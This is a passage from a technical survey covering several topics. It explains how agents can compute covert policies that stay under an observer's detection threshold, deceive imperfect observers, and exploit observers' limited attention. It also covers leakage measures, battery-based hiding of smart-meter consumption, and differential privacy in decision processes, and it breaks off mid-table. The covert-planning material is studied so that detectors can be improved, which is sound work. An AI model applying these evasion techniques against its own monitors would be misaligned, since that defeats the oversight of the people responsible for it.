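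Searching over policies with memory is intractable, so Ma and colleagues use gradient ascent to look for memoryless policies, with a penalty for exceeding the detection limit. They do not prove that the method converges. Their experiment uses a 10 by 10 grid on which the normal user and the agent have different goals. Three sensors detect anyone in range with a probability of at most 0.8, which falls with distance and is lower still in two kinds of shaded square. The threshold is 3 and the detection limit is 20%.

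| Chance of slipping to each side | Reward with no detection limit | Reward of the covert policy | Reward lost | Covert policy detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.76 | 6.30 | 7% | 17% |
| 0.10 | 5.6 | 5.1 | 9% | 9% |
| 0.15 | 4.2 | 3.47 | 17% | 9% |

Without the limit, the observer detects the agent with a probability of about 99% in all three settings. The same three sensors catch few agents that plan around them, so a designer who tests a layout only against agents that ignore the sensors will greatly overestimate how well it detects intruders. Ma and colleagues suggest using the computed covert policy as a counterexample when improving the observer.

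In the two noisier settings, the covert policy uses less than half of its detection allowance and still gives up reward. This suggests that better covert policies exist, so the losses in the table may overstate how much reward an agent must give up to stay hidden.

Ma and colleagues also tested each policy at the other noise levels. An agent using the policy computed for the noisiest grid is detected 33% of the time on the least noisy one, well over the limit. With the policy computed for the least noisy grid, detection stays below 10% on the noisier ones. They conjecture that noise in the environment helps conceal the agent. If this holds more widely, a sensor is more useful where movement is predictable, because less of what it detects can be attributed to chance.

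### What one threshold guarantees

The limit of 20% applies to a single threshold. For any other test, one can split the records into two groups. The agent's records above the threshold have a total probability of at most 0.2, and every other record is at most $e^3\approx20$ times as likely under the agent's policy as under the normal user's. A test that wrongly accuses a normal user with probability $f$ therefore detects the agent with a probability of at most

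$$0.2+20f.$$

An observer who accepts one false accusation in a thousand catches the agent at most 22% of the time. At one in a hundred the limit is 40%, and at one in twenty-five or more there is no limit. A covert policy of this kind may hide the agent only from observers who accept very few false accusations.

A supervisor who adds a sensor should also reconsider the threshold. Suppose the agent always leaves a record that a normal user leaves once in 21 times. The likelihood ratio is 21, just above the threshold of $e^3$, so the test always detects the agent. A new sensor might split this record into two versions. The agent leaves each version half the time, while the normal user's copies of the record split 55% to 45%. The ratios become about 19 and 23, so with the old threshold the test detects the agent only half the time. The rate of false accusations also falls by more than half,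 so the supervisor can lower the threshold and recover the lost detections.

### Looking harmless with probability one

A defender may know what legitimate users want without knowing how often they take each route. Jie Fu studies this case in *On Almost-Sure Intention Deception Planning that Exploits Imperfect Observers* (2022). A legitimate user wants to reach certain states with probability 1 while avoiding others. The attacker must achieve a different goal of the same kind, also with probability 1, and every record it leaves must be one that a legitimate user could have produced.

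The decision procedure has three steps:

1. Find the states from which a legitimate user can still succeed with certainty. In each of them, an action is *permissible* if it cannot take the user out of this set.
2. Pair each state with the set of states that the defender considers possible. After each move, the defender keeps the states in which the observed action is permissible, collects their possible successors and removes those that don't fit the new observation. If the defender cannot see actions, the update allows every permissible one.
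3. In this enlarged MDP, look for a policy that reaches the attacker's target with probability 1 and never enters an unsafe state or makes the defender's set empty.

If the set is empty, no legitimate user could have left the record, so the defender has detected the attacker. Otherwise, the attacker needs to remember only the defender's current set. The procedure takes time polynomial in the size of the enlarged MDP, which can be exponentially larger than the original.

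The defender's set can exclude the true state. Suppose the bridge never closes, legitimate couriers must avoid the hill road, and the company sees only that a courier is "on a road". If she takes the hill road, the company wrongly concludes with certainty that she is on the bridge, because that is the only place a legitimate courier could be. If the company could see which way she turned at the depot, its set would become empty at once.

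Fu proves that any strategy that deceives a defender who sees actions also deceives one who doesn't. In a grid example with sensors that switch on and off at random, the user's and attacker's aims conflict, so a defender who saw every state would always detect the attack. With one layout, the attacker can succeed unnoticed from 68% of the combinations in the enlarged MDP if the sensors report only presence or absence. This falls to 47% if the sensors report the exact square, and to 4% if the defender also sees actions. Even those 4% don't help the attacker at the start, because the defender knows where it begins.

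The procedure ignores frequencies, so behavior can count as "unnoticed" even if an honest agent would almost never produce it. If couriers must head for a bridge that closes one morning in four, and use the hill road when it is closed, a courier who appears on the hill road every morning has left no impossible record. An honest courier would have 20 such mornings in a row about once in a trillion times. For records of limited length, Fu's condition amounts to a finite KL divergence from a user who takes every permissible action with positive probability, but the divergence need not be small.

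A designer can therefore use the procedure to find blind spots that can be closed without statistics on legitimate behaviour. If the procedure finds no strategy for the attacker, any attack that is sure to reach its target has some chance of leaving a record that proves the attack happened. If it finds one, the defender needs either a different layout or knowledge of how often legitimate users take particular actions.

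### Sensors that the observer chooses to read

The agents above know the sensor layout and plan around it. The courier can reduce the divergence to 0 against a camera on either the bridge or the ferry, but only if she knows which one the company installed. *Reactive Synthesis of Sensor Revealing Strategies in Hypergames on Graphs* (2024) examines the value of hiding some sensors from an adversary who sees the whole state and can jam the sensors it knows about. Hidden sensors can help the defender, but the defender gains nothing by departing from the behaviour the adversary expects unless it reveals one of them. The paper leaves open where to place hidden sensors.

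An observer with many sensors may be able to read only a few at a time. Karabag, Milzman and Topcu (2025), in *Deceptive Planning Exploiting Inattention Blindness*, model an observer who picks the sensors whose readings should most improve its decisions, given what it believes about its opponent. If the opponent behaves as expected, this criterion limits how much the observer loses compared with seeing everything. If the opponent deviates, the observer can keep choosing sensors based on its mistaken beliefs and never discover the mistake. For example, a company convinced that its courier never uses the hill road would have no reason to check the hill camera. Checking it on a few randomly chosen mornings would take a little attention, but it would give the company a chance to see her there regardless of its beliefs.

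## Counting the bits a program or protocol gives away

Someone observing a program that handles a secret may see its output, its running time or the messages it sends. *Quantitative information flow* is the study of how much these reveal about the secret. Mestel (2019), in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, contrasts it with an older requirement called noninterference, under which no information about one user's actions may reach another. A login page can't meet that requirement, because each rejected guess rules out a password, so it is more useful to measure how much the page leaks.

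### The channel matrix and the best guess

The *prior* $\pi$ gives the observer's probability for each value of the secret before the program runs. The *channel matrix* $C$ has a row for each secret and a column for each observation, and the entry $C(x,y)$ is the probability of observing $y$ when the secret is $x$. *Studying Maximum Information Leakage Using Karush-Kuhn-Tucker Conditions* (2009) describes both programs and anonymity protocols this way.

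Suppose a thief with a stolen bank card can test one four-digit PIN, 1234, on a checker that reports "match" or "no match". The matrix has 10,000 rows and two columns. The row for 1234 has its 1 under "match", and every other row has its 1 under "no match".

The *prior vulnerability* is the observer's chance of guessing the secret in one attempt before the observation. The *posterior vulnerability* is the average chance afterwards:

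$$V(\pi)=\max_x \pi(x),\qquad V(\pi,C)=\sum_y\max_x \pi(x)\,C(x,y).$$

*Min-entropy leakage*, which Mestel credits to Geoffrey Smith, is $\log_2$ of the posterior vulnerability divided by the prior one. If all PINs are equally likely, the thief starts with a chance of 1 in 10,000. The sum over the two answers is 2 in 10,000, so the chance doubles and the leakage is 1 bit. The mutual information between the PIN and the answer is only 0.0015 bits, because the answer is almost always "no match". (The later comparison of measures takes up such disagreements.)

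The leakage depends on the prior. If a tenth of customers choose 1234 and the other PINs are equally likely, the thief's chance of guessing the PIN rises only from 10% to 10.009%, a leakage of 0.0013 bits. The thief would have guessed 1234 anyway, so the test helps only when it rules out 1234.

These figures are averages over the two answers, and the same ratio makes little sense for a single answer. After "no match", the thief has ruled out the likeliest PIN, but the best remaining guess succeeds 0.01% of the time instead of 10%, so the ratio gives a leakage of about −10 bits. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (2025) proposes a measure for single outputs.

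### Attackers with other aims

A *gain function* $g(w,x)$ states how much an attacker gains, between 0 and 1, from choosing $w$ when the secret is $x$. One replaces the chance of a correct guess with the best expected gain and computes the ratio as before. The result is the *g-leakage*:

$$\mathcal L_g=\log_2\frac{\sum_y\max_w\sum_x \pi(x)\,C(x,y)\,g(w,x)}{\max_w\sum_x\pi(x)\,g(w,x)}.$$

Min-entropy leakage is the case where the attacker gains 1 for guessing the exact secret and 0 otherwise. The table lists three attackers who each see one answer from the checker, with all PINs equally likely.

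| What the attacker may do next | Expected gain before | Expected gain after | g-leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the PIN once | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 1 bit |
| Guess the PIN three times | 0.0003 | 0.0004 | 0.415 bits |
| Guess the first two digits once | 0.01 | 0.0101 | 0.014 bits |

A designer rarely knows the attacker's aim or prior. The *capacity* of a channel is its largest leakage over all priors, and for min-entropy leakage it has a simple formula, the sum of the column maxima:

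$$\log_2\sum_y\max_x C(x,y).$$

For the checker this is $\log_2(1+1)=1$ bit. No gain function has a larger capacity, a result researchers call the "miracle" theorem. *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (2016) therefore describes this number as the most robust estimate of leakage.

The formula also covers secrets that the program never handles. Mestel proves that, restricted to outputs that can occur, it gives the exact maximum that an output can leak about anything related to the input. Suppose a bank has 11,110 customers, of whom 1,111 use 1234 and the rest each use a different PIN. The test leaks 0.0013 bits about the PIN, as before. But if the thief wants to know whose card it is, a guess before the test is right 1 time in 11,110. A match leaves 1,111 candidates and a failure leaves 9,999, so after the test a guess is right on average 2 times in 11,110. The chance of a correct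 guess has doubled, which means the test leaks one bit about the owner.

### Programs as decision processes

The checker produces one answer, but most programs pass through many states, and choices made outside the program can affect their order. An operating system's scheduler, for example, decides which part of a program runs next. Suppose one part prints "a" on its first turn if a secret bit is 0 and on its third turn if the bit is 1, while another part prints "b" on its second turn. If the scheduler alternates between them, starting with the first, the output is "ab" for 0 and "ba" for 1, which reveals the bit. If it runs the first part to the end before starting the second, the output is "ab" for either value of the bit.

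An MDP can represent such a program, with the outside choices as actions and the scheduler or attacker as the policy. In *Maximizing Entropy over Markov Processes*, Biondi, Legay and colleagues use a closely related model in which each transition probability can take any value in a given range. Each state combines the values of the public variables with what the observer knows about the private ones. The ranges cover everything the designer doesn't know in advance, including the prior and the attacker's inputs.

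In a deterministic program, the secret $X$ fixes the visible run $Y$ once the outside choices are fixed. Then $H(Y\mid X)=0$, so

$$I(X;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)=H(Y).$$

For a deterministic program, the leakage, measured as mutual information, equals the entropy of what the observer sees. The maximum of that entropy over all policies is the most the program can leak, and the algorithm for the patrolling robot computes it. For a randomized program, the maximum entropy is still an upper bound, but it can be far too high. For example, a program that only prints the result of a fair coin toss has an output entropy of 1 bit but leaks nothing.

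Biondi and colleagues apply this to a login page that asks for a username and then, if the username exists, a password. Each attempt has three visible outcomes: an unknown username, a wrong password or a successful login. The entropy is highest when all three are equally likely, so the page leaks at most $\log_2 3 \approx 1.585$ bits per attempt, however many users it has or how long their passwords are.

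Their other example contains a loop. A user who enters a wrong password can try again, unless the guess is on a blacklist of common passwords, in which case the page locks the user out. Let $a$ be the probability that a guess is right and $b$ the probability that a wrong guess is on the blacklist. The expected number of tries is $1/(1-(1-a)(1-b))$. Each try contributes $h(a)$ bits, plus $h(b)$ bits if the guess is wrong, so the total entropy is

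$$H=\frac{h(a)+(1-a)\,h(b)}{1-(1-a)(1-b)}.$$

If the blacklist may be empty, the leakage has no maximum, for the same reason as with the robot at the charging point. Biondi and colleagues conclude that some version of the page would leak the whole secret, however long it is. They show that a maximum exists if the blacklist must cover at least 30% of passwords. By the formula, that maximum is 3.41 bits, reached when each guess has a 9% chance of being right.

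| Smallest permitted value of $b$ | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.41 bits |
| 0.1 | 5.11 bits |
| 0.01 | 8.48 bits |
| 0 | no maximum |

The first row offers less protection than it seems to. A blacklist that covers 30% of passwords catches 30% of wrong guesses only if the attacker picks passwords uniformly at random. An attacker who knows the list can avoid it, which makes $b$ zero. Then only the size of the secret limits the leakage, at 13.3 bits for a random PIN. *Information Leakage of Non-Terminating Processes* (Biondi, Legay and colleagues, 2014) extends the analysis to programs that run forever. A finite secret can leak only a finite amount, so its leakage per step tends to zero.

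### When secrets react to outputs

The channel matrix assumes that the secret comes first and the output follows. Alvim, Andrés and Palamidessi, in *Information Flow in Interactive Systems*, give an example where the order is reversed. A website offers a cheap or an expensive product with equal probability, and a poor or a rich buyer then takes the offer. The offer is public and the type of buyer is secret. Suppose a poor buyer takes two thirds of the cheap offers and one third of the expensive ones. By Bayes' rule, the matrix entry for a cheap offer given a poor buyer is 2/3. If poor buyers take only a sixth of the expensive offers, the entry rises to 4/5, even though the website hasn't changed. The matrix therefore doesn't describe the website alone, and computing a capacity by holding the matrix fixed and varying the prior makes no sense.

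Alvim and colleagues instead treat the system as a channel with memory and feedback. Let $A_t$ be the secret input at step $t$, $B_t$ the output that follows it, and $A^t$ and $B^t$ the sequences up to that step. The *directed information* from inputs to outputs is

$$I(A^T\to B^T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}I(A^t;B_t\mid B^{t-1}).$$

Each term measures how much the newest output depends on the inputs so far, given the earlier outputs. The flow in the other direction, through the feedback, is

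$$I(B^T\to A^T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}I(A_t;B^{t-1}\mid A^{t-1}),$$

and the two flows add up to the mutual information $I(A^T;B^T)$.

For a two-step example, suppose the courier can choose between two roads that are always open. Each evening the company tosses a coin to pick a recommended road and posts it on a public board. The courier picks Monday's road with her own coin toss, and on Tuesday she follows Monday's recommendation. The mutual information between her roads and the board is 1 bit, all of it from feedback, since Monday's recommendation determines Tuesday's road. The directed information from her roads to the board is 0 because the board never depends on anything she does.

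Now suppose each recommendation matches the road she took that day with probability 3/4. The mutual information is still 1 bit, but the directed information is 0.189 bits, all from Monday's recommendation. Feedback accounts for the other 0.811 bits.

Alvim and colleagues count only the directed information as leakage and assume the observer already knows how people react to outputs. This suits a designer who wants to know what the board does with the courier's choices. But even when the leakage is zero, someone planning to intercept her could still use the board to predict her choices, because they know how she reacts to it.

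An ordinary channel matrix does exist if one redefines the secret as Monday's road and a rule for Tuesday, such as "follow the recommendation" or "always take the bridge", instead of the two roads. Once the road and the rule are fixed, the board's behaviour has fixed probabilities. Alvim and colleagues call such rules reaction functions and note that they correspond to deterministic schedulers, which in an MDP are deterministic policies.

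Mestel also uses strategies as inputs, for both the user with the secret and the observer. In a deterministic system, the min-entropy capacity is then $\log_2$ of the largest number of different records the observer could see with one strategy. A thief who tests three PINs can see four different records (a match on the first, second or third test, or no match), which gives 2 bits.

Mestel proves that in a deterministic system with finitely many states, the capacity grows either logarithmically or linearly with time, and that a polynomial-time algorithm can tell which. For example, a lamp that a user can switch on once and never off gives $n+1$ possible records after $n$ steps, so 1,000 steps leak about 10 bits. If the user can switch it on and off at will, they leak 1,000 bits. Mestel calls the logarithmic case "safe" and the linear case "dangerous", but even the safe case may leak too much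 of a short secret, since 10 bits is most of the information in a four-digit PIN.

### Adding up several runs

If several observations are independent given the secret, their joint mutual information with the secret is at most the sum of the mutual information each has with it separately. *Strong Asymptotic Composition Theorems for Mutual Information Measures* (2020) calls this kind of bound a "weak" composition theorem. The bound also holds for the capacity formula.

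For the PIN checker, each test has a capacity of 1 bit, so the bound for 100 tests is 100 bits. The bound allows for every combination of 100 answers, but at most one test can match, so only 101 combinations are possible. The true capacity is therefore $\log_2 101$, or about 6.7 bits.

The bound also does not account for the size of the secret. *The Asymptotic Behaviour of Information Leakage Metrics* (2024) notes that leakage cannot exceed a limit set by the secret's distribution. Suppose a noisy sensor reports an evenly distributed secret bit correctly 3/4 of the time. One report leaks 0.189 bits of mutual information, so the bound for ten reports is 1.89 bits, although the secret contains only one bit. The ten reports leak 0.84 bits. A "strong" composition theorem gives the limit and how fast leakage approaches it. The 2020 paper proves that mutual information and the capacity formula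 approach their limits at the same exponential rate.

Adding up the leakage of separate reports can also underestimate the total. If the secret bit is 0 with probability 0.9, the observer should still guess 0 after any single report, so the min-entropy leakage of one report is 0. But ten reports together raise the chance of a correct guess from 90% to 97%. Summing gives a valid bound for capacities, but not for min-entropy leakage under a particular prior.

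It can also fail if the runs depend on each other. Suppose a program's first run prints a random bit and its second run prints the secret bit, flipped if the first output was 1. Each output alone is a fair coin toss, but together they reveal the secret.

*Observer-Quotient Security* (2026) gives a bound that covers this case. Suppose that, whatever the observer has already seen, replacing one possible secret with another changes the distribution of session $j$'s output by at most $\varepsilon_j$ in total variation. Then the total variation between the complete records under the two secrets is at most $\sum_j\varepsilon_j$. In the flipped-bit example, $\varepsilon_2=1$ because an observer who has seen the first output can determine the secret from the second.

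How loose this bound is depends on how the sessions leak. Suppose each of 100 sessions has $\varepsilon_j=0.01$, so the sum is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. If each session tosses a coin that lands heads with probability 0.505 for one secret and 0.495 for the other, the total variation after all 100 is only 0.08. If each session instead has a 1% chance of printing the secret, the total variation is 0.63.

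## A smart meter whose battery hides household consumption

A smart meter reports a household's electricity use at short intervals, and software can often tell from the total which appliances are running. Arrieta and Esnaola (2017), in *Smart Meter Privacy via the Trapdoor Channel*, cite work that identified even the television channel being watched, and note that the Dutch Senate blocked two smart-meter bills in 2009 over privacy. Unlike the taxi, which could send its map server fake queries, a household must report true readings because it pays for what it draws from the grid. But it can use a rechargeable battery to change when it draws the power.

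In period $t$ the household uses $X_t$ units, the meter records $Y_t$ units drawn from the grid, and the battery starts with a charge $S_t$ between 0 and its capacity $m$. If the battery wastes nothing,

$$S_{t+1}=S_t+Y_t-X_t.$$

A controller chooses $Y_t$, possibly at random, and must meet the demand without overfilling the battery. The utility sees every reading and knows both the controller's policy and the statistics of the demand. Li, Khisti and Mahajan (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy for Smart Metering Systems with a Rechargeable Battery*, minimize the *leakage rate*, the long-run mutual information per period:

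$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\,I(X_1,\dots,X_T,S_1;\,Y_1,\dots,Y_T).$$

The initial charge $S_1$ adds at most $\log_2(m+1)$ bits in total, so it does not affect the rate. Demand does not react to the readings, so there is no feedback for directed information to separate out.

In the smallest case, demand is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently in each period, and the battery holds one unit. Without the battery, the meter leaks 1 bit per period. Suppose the controller ignores demand and draws a unit from the grid whenever the battery is empty and nothing whenever it is full. This policy also leaks 1 bit per period, because each reading equals the previous period's demand, so the utility still learns all of the household's consumption, one period late.

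### The observer's belief becomes the state

How much a reading reveals depends on what the utility has already inferred from earlier ones. Shi and colleagues faced the same difficulty with their hidden secrets, where no fixed cost per move could represent the leak. Li and colleagues obtain a cost for each period in three steps:

1. They prove that the controller can ignore past demand. For any policy that uses it, another policy uses only the current demand, the current charge and the past readings, and leaks no more. The total leakage is then the sum of what each reading reveals about the current demand and charge, given the earlier readings.
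2. They replace the past readings with the utility's belief $\pi(x,s)$, the probability it gives to demand $x$ and charge $s$ just before the next reading.
3. They define an action as a whole table $a(y\mid x,s)$, which gives the probability of each reading for every combination of demand and charge. The controller looks up the row that applies.

The third step matters most because the table includes what the controller would have done with other demands and battery charges. The information leaked in a period is therefore $I(a;\pi)$, the mutual information between the reading and the pair of demand and charge, and it depends only on the belief and the table.

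After a reading $y$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief. If $Q(x'\mid x)$ is the probability that demand moves from $x$ to $x'$, then

$$\varphi(\pi,y,a)(x',s')=\frac{\sum_x Q(x'\mid x)\,a(y\mid x,s'+x-y)\,\pi(x,s'+x-y)}{\Pr(y\mid\pi,a)}.$$

These beliefs are the states of a new MDP, whose Bellman equation is

$$J+v(\pi)=\min_a\Big\{I(a;\pi)+\sum_y\Pr(y\mid\pi,a)\,v\big(\varphi(\pi,y,a)\big)\Big\}.$$

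The controller picks the table that minimizes leakage in this period plus the expected effect of the new belief on later leakage. The function $v$ measures how much more the household will leak in the long run starting from one belief rather than another. If $J$ and $v$ solve the equation, $J$ is the lowest possible leakage rate and the minimizing tables form an optimal policy.

This is an ordinary dynamic programme, but its states and actions are probability distributions, so there are infinitely many of each. Li and colleagues suggest solving it approximately, for example with POMDP solvers that exploit the concavity of the value function.

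### Half a bit with a one-unit battery

With a one-unit battery, the controller has a choice only when demand and charge are equal. The best policy then tosses a fair coin.

| Demand | Charge before | Reading | Charge after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 or 1, by coin toss | same as the reading |
| 1 | 1 | 0 or 1, by coin toss | same as the reading |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the utility considers the battery equally likely to be empty or full. Each row then has probability 1/4. A reading of 1 has probability 1/8 from each of the first two rows, which leave the battery full, and 1/4 from the third row, which leaves it empty. After a reading of 1, the utility therefore still considers both charges equally likely. The same holds after a reading of 0, so its belief about the charge never changes and every period leaks the same amount:

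$$I(X,S;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X,S)=1-\tfrac12\times1=\tfrac12\text{ bit}.$$

The subtracted half bit comes from the coin toss, which happens half the time. Varodayan and Khisti proposed this policy in 2011 and found numerically that it leaks half a bit. Li and colleagues derive this value exactly and prove that no policy leaks less.

Their proof uses the net charge $W=S-X$, which is negative if the battery cannot meet the demand alone. Adding the reading to $W$ gives the next charge. A reading therefore reveals at least the utility's uncertainty about $W$ beforehand minus its uncertainty about the next charge afterwards. Each new demand adds $H(S-X)-H(S)$ to the utility's uncertainty, where both entropies are conditional on the past readings. A finite battery cannot store a growing amount of uncertainty, so in the long run at least as much must leave through the meter as demand adds. If the utility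 thinks that the battery is empty with probability $p$, the amount added is

$$\big(1+\tfrac12h(p)\big)-h(p)=1-\tfrac12h(p),$$

which is never below 1/2.

### Larger batteries

The same argument gives the lowest leakage rate for any independent demand:

$$J^*=\min_{\theta}\,\{H(S-X)-H(S)\},$$

where $\theta$ is the distribution of the charge $S$, which is independent of $X$. The optimal controller needs no memory. If $\theta^*$ is the best distribution and the net charge is $w$, it draws $y$ units with probability $P_X(y)\,\theta^*(y+w)/\Pr(W=w)$. The readings then have exactly the same statistics as the demand, although they still carry some information about it. The controller also never draws more than the household's maximum demand, since such a reading would suggest that demand was high and the battery low.

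For the demand of 0 or 1 with equal probability, the minimum has a simple form:

$$J^*=\log_2\frac{1}{\cos\!\big(\pi/(m+3)\big)}.$$

(If one writes the probability of each net charge as a square, the condition for a minimum becomes an eigenvalue equation on a chain of $m+2$ points.)

| Battery capacity | Lowest leakage, bits per period |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.306 |
| 3 | 0.208 |
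| 4 | 0.150 |
| 10 | 0.043 |
| 20 | 0.014 |

For large batteries, doubling the capacity cuts the leakage to about a quarter.

Li and colleagues also compute the leakage for a house with six identical appliances, each on half the time. Without a battery, the house leaks 2.33 bits per period. A battery that can run one appliance for five periods reduces this to 0.462 bits, and one that can run it for six reduces it to 0.377. Choosing among the possible draws with equal probability leaks only slightly more with small batteries, but the gap widens as capacity grows.

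For demand distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, the analysis gives only bounds on the lowest leakage. With a battery capacity of 10, these are 0.007 and 0.072 bits. The lower bound falls with the inverse square of the capacity, while the upper bound falls more slowly, with the inverse of the capacity.

### When demand follows a pattern

Real demand is correlated from one period to the next, since a washing machine that is on now will probably still be on in five minutes. The Bellman equation covers demand that depends on the previous period. Including more past periods in the state covers longer patterns but makes the belief larger. Li and colleagues leave out the predictable daily cycle, which they say does not affect privacy. They give no simple formula for correlated demand.

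Arrieta and Esnaola avoid modelling the demand at all. If the household never uses more than one unit per period, their controller works in blocks of $m+1$ periods. If the battery already holds enough for the block, the controller draws nothing. Otherwise, it draws one unit in every period, and the battery cannot overflow because the household uses more than the battery held at the start. The utility sees one yes-or-no choice per block, so for any pattern of demand the leakage is at most

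$$\frac{1}{m+1}\text{ bits per period}.$$

With a capacity of 20, this is 0.048 bits, compared with 0.014 for the independent demand in the table. The controller must know the block's total demand before the block begins, so in practice it needs a good forecast. The bound is also tighter if the household's average use is known. For example, a household whose average use is a tenth of its maximum will draw full power in about a tenth of the blocks, which limits the leakage to 0.469 bits per block.

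A solar panel gives the controller a source of energy that does not appear in the meter readings. *Increasing Smart Meter Privacy Through Energy Harvesting and Storage Devices* (Tan, Gündüz and Poor, 2013) shows numerically that a renewable source and a battery together can greatly reduce leakage, and computes the trade-off between leakage and wasted energy. *Smart Meter Privacy with Renewable Energy and a Finite Capacity Battery* (Giaconi and Gündüz, 2016) derives Bellman equations for this combination.

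### One revealing evening

Arrieta and Esnaola prove that no controller can improve on their bound for every household, and their example also shows that a utility can learn a household's entire consumption even when the leakage rate is low. In the example, a household tosses a coin at the start of each block of $m+1$ periods to decide whether to use full power or none throughout the block. A battery of capacity $m$ is too small to supply or absorb a full block, so a utility that knows the initial charge can work out every block from the readings. With $m=9$, the leakage rate is only 0.1 bits per period because the household's consumption contains only one bit of information per block.

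A leakage rate also averages over time, so a short failure barely changes it. Suppose a meter takes a reading every 15 minutes, demand is independent across periods and the battery has a capacity of 4. If the controller fails for four hours one evening, the utility sees the true demand in all 16 periods, but the average leakage for the year rises only from 0.1504 to 0.1508 bits per period.

Even a controller that works perfectly cannot hide a long absence. Over any stretch of time, total demand differs from the total of the readings by at most the battery's capacity. If a household with a one-unit battery has 20 readings of 0 in a row, it used at most one unit during that time, and a burglar could conclude that nobody was home. In the model, the probability of 20 periods in a row without demand is about one in a million, so such runs barely affect the average leakage. Long absences are more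 common in real households, which go on holiday.

### Learned policies and real data

*Privacy-Aware Time-Series Data Sharing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Erdemir, Dragotti and Gündüz, 2020) applies the belief-state method to location traces. The user reports a false location at each step, and the cost is the leakage plus a penalty for the distance from the true location. One neural network outputs the table of reporting probabilities, and another estimates the long-run cost of each belief. The model includes the transition probabilities, so learning is used here to solve the Bellman equation approximately.

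The test of the method used one person's GPS data, reduced to 16 places, and a separate network trained to predict the true location from the reports. A higher prediction loss means the network predicted worse.

| Reports, with an average error of 5.7 km | Computed leakage | Loss, using one past report | Loss, using five past reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-state method | 0.20 | 1.25 | 0.73 |
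| Method that looks back only one step | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.48 |

An adversary who saw the true past locations would have a loss of 0.36 or 0.28. The belief-state method protects better in both tests, but both methods lose much of their protection when the adversary uses more history. Erdemir and colleagues computed the leakage by assuming that each location depends only on the previous one. The adversary's improvement with more history suggests that this assumption is false for the data, so the computed leakage may differ from the real leakage. In a later paper, *Active Privacy-Utility Trade-off Against Inference in Time-Series Data Sharing* (2022), they also measure the adversary's chance of identifying the secret and test the policies on data about smoking.

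In *Learning Defensive Policies against Diverse Inference Attacks for Smart Meter Privacy*, Zhang and Mustafa (2026) measure protection by how badly appliance-recognition software performs. Their controller charges or discharges the battery to imitate one of ten recorded appliance patterns. During training, it is rewarded for making the household's original load hard for a neural network to reconstruct. They tested it with an 8 kWh battery on recorded household data against six recognition programs not used in training.

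On the British data, the new method raised the programs' error in estimating each appliance's power by an average of 107% and lowered their F1 score by 79%. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the programs detect when an appliance is on. The older method, a learned controller that minimizes mutual information, raised the error by 94% and lowered the F1 score by 73%. The increase in error was statistically significant for 22 of the 24 combinations of program and appliance with the new method and for 15 with the older one. Battery capacity mattered here too, with the F1 score falling by 42% with a 4 kWh battery and by 83% with a 12 kWh battery.

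The protection varied from day to day. On the main test day, a Monday in spring, the F1 score fell from 0.77 to 0.16. On a winter Friday in the same house it fell only from 0.69 to 0.36, and on a Saturday in another house from 0.84 to 0.57, so the software could still detect appliances fairly well there.

These recognition programs also stayed fixed throughout the tests, so Zhang and Mustafa do not show how well the controller would work against attackers who adapt to the altered readings. The leakage rate does account for an observer who knows the controller's policy, if the model of demand is correct.

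## Differential privacy for rewards, policies and trajectories

A smart meter's leakage rate is an average over readings, and computing it requires a model of the household's demand. *Differential privacy*, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006 for queries to databases, needs no assumption about what the observer already believes. A *mechanism* $M$ is a random procedure that turns a sensitive input into an output. It is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every two adjacent inputs $x$ and $x'$ and every set $S$ of outputs,

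$$\Pr[M(x)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')\in S]+\delta .$$

If $\delta=0$, no output can multiply the observer's odds between $x$ and $x'$ by more than $e^{\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon=1$, an observer who considers the two equally likely can become at most 73% sure of either. A positive $\delta$ leaves a small allowance for outputs that reveal more.

*Differentially Private Reward Functions in Policy Synthesis for Markov Decision Processes* gives typical values of 0.1 to 10 for $\varepsilon$ and 0 to 0.05 for $\delta$. The upper end of the $\varepsilon$ range guarantees very little, since at $\varepsilon=10$ a single output may multiply the odds by 22,000.

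### Which two inputs must look alike

The definition protects nothing until someone decides which inputs count as adjacent. The work on decision processes uses four main versions:

- two reward functions that differ in one entry, by at most $b$
- two vectors of transition probabilities that differ in two entries, by at most $b$ in total (changing only one entry would break the sum of 1)
- two trajectories of equal length that differ in at most $k$ positions
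- two sets of training data that differ in one user's episodes

The guarantee is weaker for inputs that are further apart. If two inputs are $j$ adjacent steps apart and $\delta=0$, seeing the output can change the odds between them by a factor of at most $e^{j\varepsilon}$.

Two general properties make the definition practical. The first is *post-processing*, which means that any computation on the output keeps the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ as long as it doesn't use the sensitive input again. This is true because each set of final results comes from some set of mechanism outputs, and the inequality already holds for that set. The property is the counterpart of the data-processing inequality.

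The second is *composition*, which bounds the privacy loss from repeated releases. If two mechanisms use independent noise on the same input, the probabilities of their outputs multiply, and so do the factors $e^{\varepsilon_1}$ and $e^{\varepsilon_2}$. Together the two releases are $(\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2,\ \delta_1+\delta_2)$-differentially private.

### Adding noise to the reward before planning

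Suppose the courier's depot leads to two roads that are always open, which gives three states. The hill road is worth 5 to her and the bridge is worth 2, and she wants to hide these values. She can add independent Gaussian noise to every entry of her reward function and then plan as if the noisy rewards were real. Planning is post-processing, so the resulting policy is as private as the noisy rewards. Her movements are equally private, because the roads don't depend on her rewards.

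The noise needs a standard deviation of

$$\sigma=\frac{b}{2\varepsilon}\Big(z+\sqrt{z^2+2\varepsilon}\Big),$$

where $z$ is the value that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds with probability $\delta$. For $b=1$, $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.01$, this gives $\sigma=2.52$. The courier takes the wrong road if the noise reverses the order of the two values. The difference between two noise terms has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2\,\sigma=3.57$, so it outweighs the gap of 3 with probability 0.20. She loses 0.20 × 3 = 0.60 on average.

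| $\varepsilon$ | Noise $\sigma$ | Chance of the wrong road | Average loss, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
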